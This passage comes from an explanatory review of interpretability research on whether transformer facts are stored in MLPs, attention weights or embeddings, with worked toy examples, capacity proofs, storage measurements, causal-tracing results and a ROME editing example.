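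The memory description does better with ordinary arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues used it to predict that keys would detect number patterns and values would promote matching results, and they were largely right. They also used it to choose which neurons to remove to make the model fail on a particular sum. It explained mistakes less well. They expected the model might get a sum wrong because too few neurons had a rule for it, but the sums it got wrong had more such neurons, on average, than the sums it got right. Those neurons promoted the right answer slightly less when the model made a mistake. Nobody checked which sums were in the training data, so this isn't a strict test on unseen inputs either.

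Vocabulary projection, the usual way of reading a value vector, wrongly suggests that entropy neurons hardly matter, when they considerably change the model's confidence. It also would not reveal that a neuron switches off an attention head, because the neuron does this through the head's attention weights and not through the words it promotes.

A lookup should work best for facts. The rule that gives the sum of 7 and 8 also gives every other sum, but nothing about the word "France" implies that the country's capital is Paris. The examples of calculation therefore don't weaken the claim that MLPs hold most facts. They also don't provide a way to test it, because a model that has never read about a country can't name its capital by either lookup or calculation.

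## The case that facts sit in embeddings and the MLP selects among them

In the accounts so far, facts are stored in MLP or attention weights. But a model also has an embedding table, with one learned vector for every token. In the toy model, the embedding of "France" only identifies the token. A trained embedding could also encode the country's capital, language and currency, so these facts would be available before the first layer. Later layers would only have to select the fact needed to complete the prompt.

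*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small transformer can learn to store facts in its embeddings and use its MLP to select among them. Attention in this model does little more than move information, as the separate-roles account claims, but the MLP does not store the facts.

### A selector worked by hand

Their mathematical construction gives every possible answer a code made of 1s and −1s. Suppose the codes have three numbers each:

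- Paris is (1, −1, 1)
- French is (−1, −1, 1)
- euro is (1, 1, −1)

The embedding of "France" consists of these three blocks in a row, followed by a 0. The relations are numbered, with capital as 1, language as 2 and currency as 3. The embedding of a relation word is zero everywhere except in the last place, which holds its number. When the model reads "France language", attention adds the two embeddings together at "language". The stream there then contains all three blocks and the number 2.

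The MLP then gives each block a penalty, which is twice the distance between the block's number and the relation's number. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute a distance, because one can respond when the relation's number is too high and the other when it is too low. For every number v in the block, the MLP then computes

ReLU(v − penalty) − ReLU(−v − penalty).

With a penalty of 0, this leaves 1 and −1 unchanged, so the block passes through. With a penalty of 2 or more, both ReLUs receive a negative input and the result is 0.

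| Block | Code | Penalty when the relation is 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, capital | (1, −1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2, language | (−1, −1, 1) | 0 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| 3, currency | (1, 1, −1) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) |

The outputs sum to (−1, −1, 1), the code for French. If the relation is currency, the penalties are 4, 2 and 0, and the result is the code for the euro.

Nothing in the MLP's weights is specific to France, so the same MLP would also work for Japan. If France changed its currency, only the third block of the France embedding would have to change.

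### Where the storage goes

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this works for N subjects and R relations, where each relation pairs the subjects at random with answers from a shared list of N. One layer is enough, and the embeddings need a length of order R log N. The logarithm appears because each code only has to be long enough to tell N answers apart. In the proof, a code has 6 log₂ N numbers, so doubling the number of answers adds only six numbers to each code. With 4,096 possible answers, each code has 72 numbers. The right answer's code scores 72 against itself, and no other code scores more than 54.

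With 16 relations, an embedding would have 16 × 72 + 1 = 1,153 numbers. The selector would need about 2,300 neurons, most of them to pass or suppress the numbers in the blocks. A key-value MLP with one neuron per subject-relation pair would need 65,536.

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this model has about as many parameters in total as one that keeps the facts in its other weights. Every subject has its own embedding, so the table for 4,096 subjects has about 4.7 million numbers. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, had proved that a model with random, fixed embeddings can store the facts if either its attention or its MLP parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In the new construction, the embedding table grows instead. The advantage is speed, because the model reads only one row of the table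 per token but has to multiply by the whole MLP matrix.

The selector doesn't have to be an MLP. In a second version of the proof, the model has no MLP and one attention head per relation. Each head's OV matrix copies one block. Its QK part makes the head attend to the subject if the prompt contains that head's relation, and otherwise to the relation word, which has only zeros in that block. A third version uses two heads per layer. Its first layer copies the blocks to the relation word, and each later layer discards half of the blocks that remain. With 16 relations, the model needs four of these later layers, or five layers in total. All three versions store the facts in the embeddings rather than in the attention or MLP weights.

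### New facts for a frozen MLP

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts covering 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations. Each subject and answer was a single token.

The models memorised every fact once the embeddings had at least 128 dimensions. This is far fewer than the 1,153 in the proof, so the learned embeddings must store facts more compactly than in separate blocks of 72 numbers. The researchers describe these embeddings as sums of overlapping vectors, one for each attribute. To check this, they fitted a linear map for each relation to predict the right answer's vector from the subject's embedding. In models with enough dimensions, the maps were almost always right for subjects left out of the fitting.

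They then tested whether the MLP had stored any of the facts. For attention heads, one way to distinguish storing from decoding was to change a fact and see which weights have to change with it. Ravfogel and colleagues did this to the MLP with all the facts at once:

1. They trained a model and froze its weights.
2. They drew a new set of random facts for all the subjects.
3. They used the linear maps in reverse to calculate an embedding for each subject that encodes its new attributes.
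4. They put these embeddings into the model and tested it on the new facts without any further training.

An MLP that had memorised the old facts would be right about one time in 4,096, but Ravfogel and colleagues report "substantial accuracy" and conclude that the MLP is a general selector. Errors on this test would not necessarily mean that the MLP stores some of the facts, since the linear maps may only approximate what it reads. In a related experiment, they changed the part of the hidden state that encodes one attribute. The model's answer for the corresponding relation changed to match, while its answers for the other relations mostly stayed the same.

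The results reversed in the control experiment, where the researchers fixed the subject embeddings at random values and trained only the other weights. The model could still memorise all the facts, but it needed at least 512 dimensions for 16 relations. The linear maps could not recover the facts from the embeddings, and accuracy in the swap test was near chance. So an MLP in the same architecture can learn to store facts or to select them, depending on whether the embeddings can change during training.

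The control also limits what the experiment shows about language models in general. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the weights of a fact-storing MLP directly, without training, and uses it for recall inside a transformer block. Both arrangements are possible, so determining which one a given model uses requires an experiment on that model. However, language models' embeddings are normally trained, so Ravfogel and colleagues' main experiment is more realistic than the control in that respect.

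### Embeddings that work like a map

Ravfogel and colleagues call this kind of memory geometric, a term they take from Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. That paper contrasts it with associative memory, in which the embeddings are arbitrary and a weight matrix W links them. Writing e_u and e_v for the embeddings of two entities, the score for a link between them is

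- e_u W e_v in an associative memory
- e_u · e_v in a geometric memory, where the link is in the embeddings themselves.

To test which kind of memory models learn, Noroozizadeh and colleagues had them memorise a star-shaped graph, in which many separate paths lead out from a central node. The training data contained every pair of neighbouring nodes. For three quarters of the paths, it also contained the question of which node comes first on the path that ends at a given node. The researchers then tested the models on this question for the remaining paths. A model using a lookup table would have to trace back through up to ten links to find the answer, without having been trained on the steps in between.

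Transformers reached up to 100% accuracy on these unseen paths, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They could do this because nodes on the same path had similar embeddings, which let the model go straight from the last node to the nearest candidate for the first. This structure appeared even in models trained only on pairs of neighbours, a task that doesn't require it.

The geometric arrangement also didn't arise because the other weights lacked space. On small graphs, models with frozen embeddings could memorise all the neighbouring pairs in a single trainable layer. In wide models, a lookup table formed after two training steps and the geometric arrangement took about 100, yet training still ended with the geometric arrangement. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace part of the effect to the way very simple networks learn, but leave open why it happens in transformers.

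How useful such a map is depends on the facts. The nodes of a path are related to one another, but Ravfogel and colleagues used random facts without that structure, and their models did poorly on chains such as "the mother of the wife of x". Answering these in one pass would require an embedding to hold a separate code for every possible chain. With 16 relations, that means 256 codes for chains of two and 65,536 for chains of four. The alternative is a wide MLP that looks up each step.

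Writing down the intermediate answer avoids the problem, because once the wife's name is in the text, its embedding supplies the next set of facts. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect on chains of up to four relations, while the accuracy of models that answered directly fell sharply as the chains got longer and the number of relations grew. A disadvantage of keeping facts in the embedding table is that the model can read an entity's row only if the entity's name appears in the text.

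### Looking for the same structure in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this structure in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe for each relation to predict the output vector of the answer's first token from the residual stream at the subject's last token. They then ranked the whole vocabulary by similarity to the prediction. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where layer 0 is the embedding before any layer has acted:

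| Subjects | Mean reciprocal rank at layer 0 | Mean reciprocal rank at the best layer | Right token ranked first at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Companies | 0.36 | 0.58 | 51% |
| Buildings | 0.31 | 0.55 | 46% |
| Films | 0.26 | 0.46 | 40% |
| Programming languages | 0.47 | 0.55 | 48% |

Repeating the experiment with only the Wikipedia and Wikidata facts that each model knew gave similar results. At the best layer, probes for three of the models ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer was right 14% to 18% of the time.

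The middle and upper layers therefore contain much of what the theory predicts, which is a subject vector from which a linear map can read many attributes. The embeddings contain considerably less of it. Anything the stream gains after layer 0 must come from the weights of the layers in between or from other words in the prompt. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early MLPs add properties of the subject to the stream, and it is a reason to think that MLPs store many of these facts.

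Even the layer 0 figures may overstate how many facts the embeddings hold. A surname is often a clue to someone's native language or country of birth, and a probe can learn to use such clues. The probes also don't show that the model uses the information they find. Ravfogel and colleagues ran the swap test only on their small models, so there is no equivalent evidence that the MLPs in pretrained models are selectors.

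The small size of embedding tables is another reason to doubt that they hold most facts. GPT-2 XL's table has 1,600 numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens, or 80 million of the model's 1.5 billion parameters (roughly 5%). Embedding tables could still hold some common facts, perhaps including the capitals that an attention head in Llama-3.1 70B seemed to supply without an MLP contributing.

### Names of several tokens

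In the main experiments, every subject had its own row in the embedding table, but most names in real text don't. "Michael Jordan" is two tokens, and the row for "Michael" is shared with every other Michael, so it can't contain one person's sport.

Another experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues shows how much this matters. They trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences about people, films and other subjects, until it completed 99.4% of a sample correctly. When each word was a token, linear probes on the averaged embeddings of the words in a name ranked the right answer first 71% of the time. After the model's only block, this fell to 52%, the reverse of the pattern in large pretrained models. In a similar experiment with a single token for each whole name, the figure from the embeddings was over 97%.

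For names of several tokens, something else has to do the embedding's job, most likely the early MLPs. In Google DeepMind's experiment with athletes, five MLP layers turned the sum of two name vectors into a representation from which a probe could read the athlete's sport. *Fact Recalling in LLMs*, a summary of that study, calls such representations "multi-token embeddings".

If the weights of the early MLPs turn "Michael" and "Jordan" into a vector that contains basketball, then those weights store the fact, even if a later layer selects it. For most names, the selector account would then refine the claim that MLPs hold most facts, with early MLPs storing the facts and later layers selecting among them. It would remain an alternative to that claim for subjects that have their own token, such as well-known countries, which are often used in experiments on factual recall.

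### Models with extra lookup tables

Some recent models do have table rows for phrases. A design called Engram, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2026, adds tables that the model looks up by the last few tokens instead of by a single one. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes the steps:

1. At each position, several hash functions turn the short phrases that end there into row numbers.
2. The model fetches those rows and joins them into one vector.
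3. It compares this vector with the residual stream to compute a gate, a number that reduces the vector's influence if it doesn't fit the context.
4. It adds the result to the stream before the block's attention layer.

"Michael Jordan" can thus have rows that "Michael" alone does not, although different phrases may share a row. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such tables in blocks 2 and 15, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has one in block 2. A variant called *Lngram* (2026) converts the residual stream into discrete symbols and uses those for the lookup, so the rows it retrieves can depend on what earlier layers have computed about the text.

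The main reason to use these tables is efficiency. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) explains that the model computes the row numbers directly from the input tokens, so it never has to search or process the whole table. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) adds that such tables increase a model's capacity with almost no extra computation per token, and that the model can keep them in ordinary computer memory and fetch rows in advance.

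These added tables aren't evidence that ordinary models keep facts in their embeddings. But in models that have them, the tables are a third place where facts could be, which a division of labour between MLPs and attention leaves out. The gate also differs from Ravfogel and colleagues' selector because it scales the whole retrieved vector by the same amount. If the rows for "Michael Jordan" contain both his sport and his birthplace, the gate can't separate them, so a later layer has to select the one relevant to the prompt.

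## Whether attention can store as much as an MLP

In most models, the embedding table is too small to hold more than a fraction of the facts, so the attention and MLP weights must hold the rest. The separate-roles account claims that the MLPs hold all of the rest, which could be explained by attention weights being bad at storing facts. Researchers have examined whether they are by proving how much attention weights could hold, and by training models whose MLPs they had shrunk, removed or frozen.

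### Turning a neuron into an attention head

Attention heads and MLP layers can both be described as soft lookups, but an MLP uses the same keys and values for every text, while a head computes them from the input text. In 2019, Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed a model whose heads can also attend to extra vectors that are learned in training and stay the same for every text, so each extra vector acts much like a neuron. The drawback is that the softmax divides a fixed total of attention between these vectors and the text, whereas a neuron in an MLP can activate without reducing the activation of the others.

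Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, avoid this competition by giving every neuron a head of its own. The head can attend to only two tokens, the current one and a dummy token that is the same in every text. If z is the match between the stream at the current token and the neuron's key vector, the head works like this:

1. The QK part gives the current token a score of 0 and the dummy token a score of −z. The softmax turns these into a weight of 1/(1 + e^−z) on the current token.
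2. The OV matrix turns the stream at the current token into z times the neuron's value vector, and turns the dummy token into zero.
3. The head therefore writes z/(1 + e^−z) times the value vector.

That last factor is a common activation function called SiLU, a smooth approximation of ReLU. In the toy model, neuron 1 had a match of 4. The converted head puts a weight of 0.98 on the current token and adds 3.93 times the value vector, where ReLU would add 4 times. For a match of −4, it adds −0.07 times the value vector, where ReLU would add nothing. Rescaling can bring SiLU arbitrarily close to ReLU.

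Replacing the MLPs this way would require 49,152 more heads per layer in GPT-3, which has 96. The number of weights doesn't have to grow, because each new head needs only the key and value vectors of the neuron it replaces, but the model would compute far less efficiently. The new heads also need an unusual mask that hides all tokens except the current one. Huben and Morris show that a head's own weights can imitate the mask, but the residual stream then needs an extra dimension for every position in the text, and they estimate that GPT-2 would need individual weights larger than a billion. They expect such a model to train badly.

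These converted heads never read an earlier token of the text, so they move no information and are neurons in another form. The construction proves that attention can store whatever an MLP stores, but it is weak evidence about what ordinary heads store, because those are few and wide and attend to the text.

### How many facts fit in one OV matrix

The rank of an OV matrix limits how many capitals a head can recall without interference, but the head can recall more if the correct capital only needs to get the highest score. Nichani and colleagues prove that if the embeddings are random vectors of length d, a matrix of rank r can store a number of pairs that grows almost in proportion to r × d. For a head in GPT-2 XL, r × d is 64 × 1,600, or 102,400.

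The "almost" covers constants and logarithmic factors, which matter at realistic sizes. In the earlier 64-dimensional example, the simple sum of outer products began to make mistakes at 200 countries, far fewer than 64 × 64 = 4,096. The proof also assumes that every subject has a different answer. If many subjects share answers, the capacity can fall to about d.

The same kind of proof shows that the capacity of an MLP with m neurons grows almost in proportion to m × d, so in both cases storage grows roughly with the number of weights. Nichani and colleagues trained both kinds of memory to at least 99% accuracy and found that their capacity grew as predicted.

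### Two ways to store the same facts

Recalling a fact from a text takes more than one matrix, because the model first has to find the subject and the relation. Nichani and colleagues studied this with prompts that hide one subject token and one relation token among meaningless ones. Their model has one layer, and its embeddings are random and fixed, so the embedding table can't store any of the facts. They prove that the model can answer every prompt correctly in either of two ways.

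In the version without an MLP, the OV matrices turn each subject into the sum of all its answers and each relation into the sum of all answers of that type. "France" adds one point each to "Paris", "French" and "euro", and "capital" adds one point each to "Paris", "Rome" and "Cairo", so only "Paris" gets two points. Chughtai and colleagues found the same kind of addition in Pythia-2.8B, although the heads there read a residual stream to which earlier MLPs had added information.

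The version with an MLP fully matches the separate-roles account. The heads only find the subject and the relation and add their embeddings together at the end of the prompt, and the MLP then turns each sum into the right answer.

Either kind of weight is enough if it grows about linearly with the number of facts, but for attention this depends on what the facts are like. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proof without an MLP requires two things:

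- The combined width of the heads must be at least the number of subjects plus the number of relations.
- The stream must be at least as long as the number of relations, and at least as long as the number of different answers one relation can have.

Suppose there are 200 countries, each with its own capital, and 10 relations, making 2,000 facts. The heads need a combined width of 210 and the stream needs a length of 200. That takes about 210 × 200 = 42,000 attention weights, or 21 times the number of facts. The MLP in the other version needs only about 2,000 weights, plus the attention weights that find the subject and the relation. Attention needs about as few weights as the MLP only if there are at least as many relations as possible answers to each one, which isn't true of capitals, birthplaces or employers. But the theorem only gives a sufficient size, and a better arrangement might need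 fewer weights.

Nichani and colleagues found that they could exchange MLP weights for attention weights and keep accuracy near 100%, as long as enough attention remained to find the subject and the relation. Their experiments used a case that favours attention, with 32 subjects, 32 relations and only 8 possible answers per relation.

### Two bits per parameter

Storage is better measured in bits than in weights, because a weight can hold more or less information. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* describes a proof by Kim and colleagues that a deep transformer with both attention and MLP layers can memorise a set of associations with far fewer parameters than associations. Nichani and colleagues point out that similar proofs save parameters by making each one extremely precise, so the total number of bits does not fall.

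Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store using invented biographies. They gave up to 20 million invented people a random name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer each, and trained models from scratch on sentences about them. Because the facts are random, a model can't guess them from other knowledge. A birth city from a list of 200 carries log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1 has stored all 7.6 bits, and one that gives it a probability of one half has stored 6.6. Apart from the name, the facts about each person contain about 47.6 bits.

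The main models were versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, in varied wording, the best of them stored about 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference beyond their effect on the number of parameters. After seeing each fact only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li then cut the MLPs to a quarter of their size or removed them. With a stream of length d, the results were:

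| MLP | Weights per layer | Bits per parameter, 1,000 exposures | Bits per parameter, 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 12d² | about 2 | about 1 |
| A quarter of the size | 6d² | about 2 | about 1 |
| None | 4d² | about 2 | below 0.7 |

After enough training, an attention weight stored about as much as an MLP weight. This is the best evidence that trained attention can store facts, because a model without MLPs can store them only in its attention weights and a small embedding table.

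Removing the MLPs left the storage per weight unchanged, but the model could store less in total because it had fewer weights. At the size of GPT-2 Small, the 12 layers have about 85 million weights, which at 2 bits each would store 170 million bits. Removing the MLPs takes away two thirds of those weights, and the remaining 28 million would store 57 million bits.

The results for 100 exposures favour MLPs, but Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to learning speed rather than capacity, since the gap closes with more training. The type of MLP had a similar but smaller effect. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as models with gated MLPs, and replacing the gated MLPs with plain ones largely removed the difference. Learning speed could still determine where ordinary language models store facts, because most facts are rare in their training text.

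### Attention against an MLP with the same number of parameters

In the biography experiments, the models without MLPs were smaller than the standard ones at the same depth and width. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* instead compares two one-layer models with equal numbers of parameters. One has many attention heads and no MLP, and the other has a single head followed by an MLP. Both had to memorise a next token for every pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 50, for a total of 2,500 associations.

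The attention-only model did better. Its accuracy rose linearly with size, while that of the model with the MLP rose more slowly. The paper nevertheless concludes that MLPs have the greater capacity. It argues that MLPs are harder to train and had not reached their potential when training ended, and it suggests that this limitation doesn't apply to large language models. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show it. The explanation also conflicts with the biography results, where models learned faster with MLPs than without. Which kind of layer learns faster apparently depends on the task and the model.

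The comparison also favored attention because its heads were as wide as the stream, and another experiment in the paper found that this width stores the most per parameter. When the number of heads stayed the same, doubling their width roughly quadrupled what they stored but only doubled their parameters. Heads in large models are usually much narrower than the stream. The result comes from a stream of 10 numbers, and nobody has shown that it holds for the far longer streams of large models. If it does, narrow heads would be an inefficient place to store facts.

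### Freezing parts instead of removing them

Another way to separate the two kinds of layer is to leave some weights at their random starting values and train the rest. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared four versions of a small Llama-style model:

- The standard version trains everything.
- Frozen-MLP trains everything except the MLPs.
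- Frozen-QK trains everything except the query and key weights. Its attention patterns still depend on the text, but training can't adjust those weights to improve them.
- MixiT replaces the attention weights with fixed random numbers, so every text gets the same pattern.

In the storage test, a two-layer model had to memorise 512² (262,144) random key-value pairs. Each value was one of 512 numbers, which takes 9 bits to specify, so the whole set contains 262,144 × 9 = 2,359,296 bits. Dong and colleagues multiplied this total by the model's accuracy and divided by its number of trainable parameters. The standard model got every pair right, so its result is 2,359,296 / 790,400, or 2.98 bits per parameter.

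In a separate test, models had to find a value in a prompt that listed up to 30 key-value pairs, which is a task for induction heads.

| Model | Trainable parameters in the storage test | Pairs memorised | Bits per parameter | Accuracy when the answer is in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Frozen-MLP | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |
| Frozen-QK | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
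| MixiT | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |

The paper's running text swaps two of these figures, giving 1.13 for Frozen-QK and 2.25 for Frozen-MLP. The correct figure for Frozen-MLP is 1.13, since the formula divides 19% of 2,359,296 bits by 394,880 parameters.

The standard model's 2.98 is also only a lower bound, because the model memorised every pair and a larger set might have given a higher figure. The other three models failed on some of the pairs, so their figures are closer to their real limits under this training. The gap between the standard model and the others may therefore be larger than measured.

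The last two tests fit the separate-roles account well. Freezing the MLPs greatly impaired memorisation but did not harm copying from the prompt. Making attention random almost destroyed copying, but the model still memorised two thirds of the pairs.

But 1.13 bits per parameter is not a measure of what attention can store. Attention has about 132,000 parameters, since freezing the query and key weights removes 66,048 trainable parameters and the value and output weights have the same number. That is only a third of what Frozen-MLP can train, and nearly all the rest are in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Frozen MLPs also still add the output of their random weights to the residual stream, which missing MLPs would not. Training was short too. At the batch sizes Dong and colleagues list for this task, 10,000 steps are 10 to 39 passes through the pairs. The biography models without MLPs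 also did poorly after limited training, but later caught up.

More surprisingly, Frozen-QK stored 31% fewer pairs than the standard model, a loss of about 731,000 bits, even though only 8% of its parameters were frozen. If the trained query and key weights had held those bits themselves, each would have held 11 bits, nearly four times the standard model's average. More likely, trained attention patterns help the rest of the model store more, for example by giving the MLPs inputs that are easier to tell apart. Dong and colleagues likewise conclude that attention and MLPs collaborate on memorisation. A supporter of the separate-roles account could accept this, since attention can make storage more efficient by moving information well.

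### What attention stores when there is an MLP

Allen-Zhu and Li think attention probably stores some facts even in models that have MLPs, because the attention layers are similar in size to the MLPs and contribute to storage when the MLPs are small or absent.

Their figures give a stronger reason to doubt that the MLP stores all the facts. A standard layer has 12d² weights and stores about 24d² bits when it is full. If all those bits were in the MLP, which has 8d² weights, each MLP weight would hold 3 bits, but the highest average for any whole model was 2.3. In the models with quarter-size MLPs, each MLP weight would have to hold 6 bits. Rounding the weights of full-size models to 8 bits after training barely reduced their capacity, so 6 bits of facts would fill three quarters of the space in every rounded weight, which is hard to believe.

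The same reasoning suggests that attention would hold roughly 23% to 38% of the facts in a full model, and MLPs the rest. If neither the MLP's weights nor attention's average more than 2.3 bits each, the MLP in a full standard layer can hold at most 18.4d² of the 24d² bits, which leaves at least 23% for attention. Attention has 4d² weights, so it can hold at most 9.2d² bits, or 38%.

This estimate assumes that 2.3 bits is a limit for each kind of layer, but it is only the highest average anyone has measured in these models. The estimate also assumes that the stored bits can be divided between layers, which may not be possible. Allen-Zhu and Li mention that removing the last layer of a nearly full model could destroy far more than that layer's share of the knowledge, but they leave the details of the experiment out of the paper.

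Attention's share would be much smaller in a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with many smaller ones and uses only a few of them for any token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a design with 32 experts per layer, where the experts have 64d² weights and attention has 4d². The model stored about 1.5 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. By the same reasoning, attention could hold at most 9% of the facts when such a model is full, because it has so few of the weights.

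Ordinary language models may store far less than they could. Much of their training text contains facts that appear only a few times, and these rare facts can interfere with learning the others. When seven eighths of the training text was about people who hardly ever reappeared, the biography models stored up to 20 times less about the remaining people after 100 exposures. A model with that much unused capacity could keep every fact in its MLPs, and if its MLPs learn faster than its attention, training might well store most facts there.

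## Whether tracing and editing reveal where a fact is stored

Finding out what a layer stores, within the limits of its capacity, takes experiments on trained models. Causal tracing and model editing, which changes weights to make the model give a new answer, have done much to persuade researchers that MLPs hold the facts. Both methods are good at showing how to influence an answer but much worse at showing which weights held the fact.

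### Early attention in Qwen models

Meng and colleagues traced facts mainly to MLPs, but they worked with GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe and colleagues tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger R1 model. For each model, the researchers used 100 factual prompts that it completed correctly and ran three tests at the last token of the subject, which gave conflicting results for Qwen.

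The restoration test is ordinary causal tracing. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLP outputs had the largest effect. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, early attention outputs also had a large effect. In the two smaller models described in most detail, this attention effect came mainly from the fourth layer.

The severing test is the one Meng and colleagues used to check whether MLPs are necessary. It shows how much of the restoration's effect disappears when the outputs of attention or the MLPs stay noisy. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where each model's effects were most concentrated:

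| Model | Effect lost when severing attention | Effect lost when severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL.

The knockout test sets the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero, without adding noise. It then measures a looser version of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate, which also counts tokens that are only close in meaning to a word from the Wikipedia passages. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the rate fell sharply without the early MLPs. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, it also fell sharply without early attention.

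Choe and colleagues trust the knockout test and conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention. They argue that severing doesn't fully suppress attention, because information can reach the same place by other routes. That may be true, but they did not trace these routes, and they argue against the severing test partly because its results contradict those of the restoration test.

### A name or a fact

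All three results could be right if early attention assembles the subject's name and stores nothing about the subject. If recall worked as in Beckmann's Michael Jordan example, the tests would give these results:

- Restoring the attention output puts "Michael" back into the stream, and the MLPs do the rest.
- Severing attention has little effect if the restored stream already contains the whole name. Severing the MLPs removes the facts.
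- Knocking out early attention leaves the MLPs with "Jordan" alone, which could be a country or any of thousands of people.

On this reading, Qwen differs from GPT-2 XL in how it puts names together, and the separate-roles account survives.

Choe and colleagues tested this idea with 100 prompts whose subjects are a single token, so there is no name to assemble. In the restoration test, early attention still played a larger role in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT family. This is good evidence that name assembly isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that attention stores facts. A head can attend to its own position, so its output at "France" may contain a copy of "France". The noisy run damages the embedding of "France", and restoring that copy would supply the later MLPs with the country's name. The restoration test can't distinguish a copy of the name from a fact about the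 country. The researchers did not repeat the severing and knockout tests on these prompts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Balancing Knowledge Updates* when they traced 1,000 prompts through Qwen2.5-7B. Attention had its strongest effect in roughly the first five layers, at both the middle and the last tokens of the subject, while MLPs mattered most in the middle layers. We would expect an effect at the middle tokens if attention were joining the parts of a name. Liu and colleagues describe early attention as a filter and router, which sounds more like moving information than storing it, but also conclude that it may work as a key-value memory.

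The model family doesn't reliably predict the result either. The knockout test suggested that recall depended on early attention in Llama-3.2-3B, and the restoration test found a significant role for early attention in GPT-2 Large. Choe and colleagues found no architectural feature that explained the differences. For example, recall seemed to depend on early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and on early attention in Qwen2.5-14B, although both have 48 layers. Meng and colleagues had suggested that attention might matter more in models with few layers, but the restoration test found no clear attention effect in GPT-2 Small, which has 12. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they were built on, so the pattern probably comes from the original training.

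### When other layers compensate

Tests that remove part of a model can also understate what that part does, because other parts may make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the most likely token. The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might therefore train the network to work around missing parts.

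In this invented example, compensation by other components masks most of an attention layer's contribution. The attention layer adds 4 points to the score for "Paris", and a late MLP subtracts 1 because "Paris" has the highest score, so the final score is 3. When we remove the attention layer, another layer that had added nothing now adds 2, and the MLP stops subtracting, so the final score is 2. Removing the attention layer lowered the score by only 1 point, although it had supplied 4.

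A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. A large effect is still good evidence that the model needs the component, because compensation would normally make the effect smaller. This is a reason to give more weight to the knockout result for Qwen's early attention than to the severing result. But McGrath and colleagues showed that compensation can happen, not that it happened in these Qwen models. One could check by comparing what early attention adds to the answer in a normal run with what the answer loses when early attention is removed.

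Compensation also makes it harder to tell where a fact is stored. If a second layer can supply "Paris" when the first cannot, the model might store the fact in both, or both layers might read it from the same earlier MLP without storing it themselves. Removing the layers one at a time gives the same result in both cases.

### Writing a fact into a matrix

Editing seems more direct than tracing because it changes weights instead of activations. If changing an MLP matrix changes the model's answer about France, it is natural to think the matrix contained the old answer.

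ROME edits the matrix W whose rows are the value vectors of one MLP layer. Let k* be the list of the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and v* an output that would make the model give the new answer. (Papers on editing call k* a key, but it is not the key vector of any one neuron.) ROME replaces W with

W_new = W + uᵀ(v* − k*W), where u is a vector with k*·u = 1.

Multiplying k* by the new matrix gives k*W + (v* − k*W), which equals v*. The part in brackets is the difference between the output we want, v*, and the output the layer gives before the edit, k*W.

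In the toy model, the two neurons have activations of 4 and 1 when the text is "France capital", and their values are 1 and −1 on the scale from "Paris" (positive) to "London" (negative). The layer's output is 3. To change the output to −3, which means "London", the edit has to add −6. With u = (1/3, −1/3), the edit adds −2 to the first value and 2 to the second, so the values become −1 and 1. The output for France is now −4 + 1 = −3. For "Spain capital", both activations are 1, so the output is still 0.

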